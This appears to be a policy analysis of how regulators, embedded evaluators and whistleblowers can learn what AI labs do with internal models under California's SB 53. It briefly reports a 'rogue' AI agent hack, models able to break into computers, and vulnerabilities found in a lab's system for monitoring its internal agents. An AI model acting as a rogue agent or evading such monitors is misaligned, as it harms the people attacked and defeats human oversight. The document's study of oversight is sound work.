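Duball reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security and the risks its models pose. In November he sued the company, saying that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A subpoena can reveal much more than a summary the company writes itself. But officials have to know there is something to ask about, and in this case they could have learned it from OpenAI's own announcement.

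Kwon and Casper describe the same circular problem in a federal bill from September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the department would first have to know which companies had such models, and it would have no reason to ask about a model that a company kept internal. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, although the register lists the companies and not their internal models.

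In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to go further and require labs to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, mentions an obvious motive besides safety, since such monitoring is expensive and could hold back smaller competitors. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern about smaller competitors has some force, but a revenue threshold would address much of it. It would also be odd to exempt a small company from monitoring a model that can break into other people's computers.

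### Who checks what labs report

SB 53 bars labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law therefore deals better with labs that lie than with labs that say nothing. Labs must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so an investigator could later compare them with what the public saw.

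The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Similarly, Kwon and Casper argue that the summaries officials receive contain the lab's conclusions without the test data behind them, so officials have to take those conclusions at face value.

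In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues are less worried about this. They accept that a lab could understate its models' risks, but they think it has "only weak incentives to mislead" because regulators could use its written reports against it if the claims turned out to be wrong.

Written records are a weaker deterrent for the advances that matter most here, because they deter a lab only if someone may later discover the truth. Discovery is likely after a public accident, but much less likely if the lab has merely understated how fast AI is improving its research. METR could question Anthropic's public statement about its speed-up because it had seen the private version.

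California officials seem to agree that the law should require more checks. On 18 November the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, transparency about automated AI research, and compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations, which are not law, would also let the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor had also recently signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

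*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law as a first step. It argues that rules written too early may be bad, but waiting leaves people exposed, so the state should begin by making companies produce evidence. It too calls for stronger evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates its own development. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

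### What labs could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what a useful report would contain. They include any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Their full list covers capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four questions:

- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
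- What share of the changes to the lab's training process does a human expert review, and how?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the lab watch for, and what would it do about them?

An honest answer to the first question would reveal most of what a lab can now hide by keeping its best model in-house. The answer to the second gives a rough measure of how much research the lab has automated, because people will probably check less of the work as AI does more of it. The lab can answer both questions without disclosing how it trains its models.

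The longer list includes better measures of research speed, such as the share of the lab's internal computing that goes to its internal models and how long those models work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days). Labs would also report scores on two tests of research and programming skill, though Charnock and colleagues warn that the best models may soon be too good for these tests to tell them apart.

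Under the proposal, a lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The level of detail would depend on how much had changed, so a lab with little new to report could mostly confirm its last report. This would reduce the burden, but the lab would again decide which changes count as significant.

METR recommends that labs act even earlier, by testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and forecasting a model's abilities before training it. It argues that training is hard to undo. A lab can end the risks of internal use by stopping it, but thieves can steal a model for as long as it exists. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has already done some of this early testing, spending 24 hours on Claude Mythos Preview before most of its staff could use it.

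Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks for disclosure "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed". Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, which quotes him, gives examples of labs publishing safety information late or not at all, even for public models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI published no safety document for GPT-4.1.

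Requiring labs to publish whatever they find could also backfire by leading them to examine themselves less closely, a concern that Charnock and colleagues attribute to METR. Because labs cannot report results from tests they never ran, the rules would have to require particular tests as well as disclosure of the results. Similarly, registering a drug trial works best when the company names its primary outcome in advance.

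### Reporting an ability without the method

Critics usually object that disclosure helps rivals and attackers and speeds up the race. The main reply is that a lab can give a regulator or an independent evaluator evidence of an ability in confidence, without revealing the method. For example, it might report that a model finished a certain research task, how often it succeeded, what it cost and when staff first saw this. It would not have to describe the model's design, training data or training method.

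How well this works depends on the objection:

| Objection | How confidential reporting helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would copy the advance | They see neither the method nor the results | Officials may leak, or later work for a rival |
| Attackers would learn how to get past safeguards | The lab gives details only to trusted experts | The agency's own computers become a target |
| Rivals would speed up if they saw a lab shift computing to its own research | The figure stays with regulators | Rumours can have the same effect |
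| Reports burden small firms | It does not help directly | Thresholds reduce the burden but create gaps |
| Regulators would impose restrictions | It does not help | The lab still has a reason to understate what it has |

The last row is the most serious. In economic models of disclosure, a firm stays silent because somebody would use the information against it. Confidential reporting keeps the information from competitors, but not from the regulator, who reads the report. Charnock and colleagues concede that private reporting cannot stop officials from finding a lab's practices inadequate. Voluntary reports are therefore likely to be least complete about the abilities that would most alarm the government.

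Confidential reports also change who gets the warning. A public milestone reaches banks, hospitals and foreign governments at the same time, while a filing in California goes to a few officials. SB 53 requires the emergency office to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. These officials might be able to act, but everyone else would depend on their judgement and willingness to speak.

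A regulator could partly solve this by announcing that some lab had crossed a threshold, without naming the lab or describing the model. Software companies often warn customers that a flaw exists before explaining it. Rivals would still learn that the advance was possible, which was enough to make De Beers start work on synthetic diamonds. But several labs are already pursuing automated research, so the others would probably learn less than the public from the news that one had got further.

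### Evaluators inside the labs

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees'. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

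OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, which makes it less likely that one evaluator's mistake or friendship with the company will decide the result. But an agreed scope could leave out the project that matters, and neither company has to explain to the public what it excludes. Employee-like access is better for finding things that nobody thought to ask about. The power to request delays is also a weakness, since at current rates of progress a few months' delay could make a finding obsolete.

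Redacting important evidence can do as much damage as a veto. For example, after Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings on Anthropic's research speed, readers had the conclusion but could not fully check the reasoning.

Outside evaluators have already published findings that the public could not have obtained alone. The most important is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Charnock and colleagues describe two other cases from 2026. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published the first assessment to compare the risks of internal use across companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

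These findings are good evidence that inspectors can learn about internal models without helping rivals much, but weaker evidence that they would catch a lab that wanted to hide something, because these labs had chosen to let them in. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data. An AI lab that invited METR could presumably end the arrangement, though outsiders would notice and could reasonably become suspicious.

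Few people can do this work, and they move between the labs, the evaluators and the government. Since working on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives the labs' reports. None of this shows bias, but an inspector who hopes to work for a lab may be reluctant to embarrass it.

Independent checking is rare even in published safety research. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, none cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim (Navaie, 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). Only one person classified the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%.

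### Whistleblowers and leaks

Employees can reveal what a lab has left out of its reports, and SB 53 protects those who do if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

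Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened these protections, for example by excluding contractors. A programmer who notices that AI agents have taken over most of the lab's research is probably not covered either, unless managing safety risks is part of the job. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but having a very capable model is not a violation. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper.

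The public cannot yet tell how often staff use these protections. The attorney general's first annual report on whistleblower complaints is due by January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined information. The report might not distinguish a serious complaint about a hidden model from any other complaint.

SB 53 does not include journalists among the people to whom staff may safely report. Current and former staff talk to journalists anyway, as they did about Q*, DeepMind's embargo on papers and the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

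These leaks have been fairly reliable about whether something exists but much less reliable about how capable it is, since reporters usually can't test a model. Sources may also want to slow their employer down, or to make the company sound impressive before a share sale.

A leak is more useful if officials or inspectors can follow it up. A regulator that reads about a secret model in the news could demand the test results, and an evaluator already inside the lab could ask to see the model. Without those powers, outsiders would know they had reason to worry but could not find out how much.
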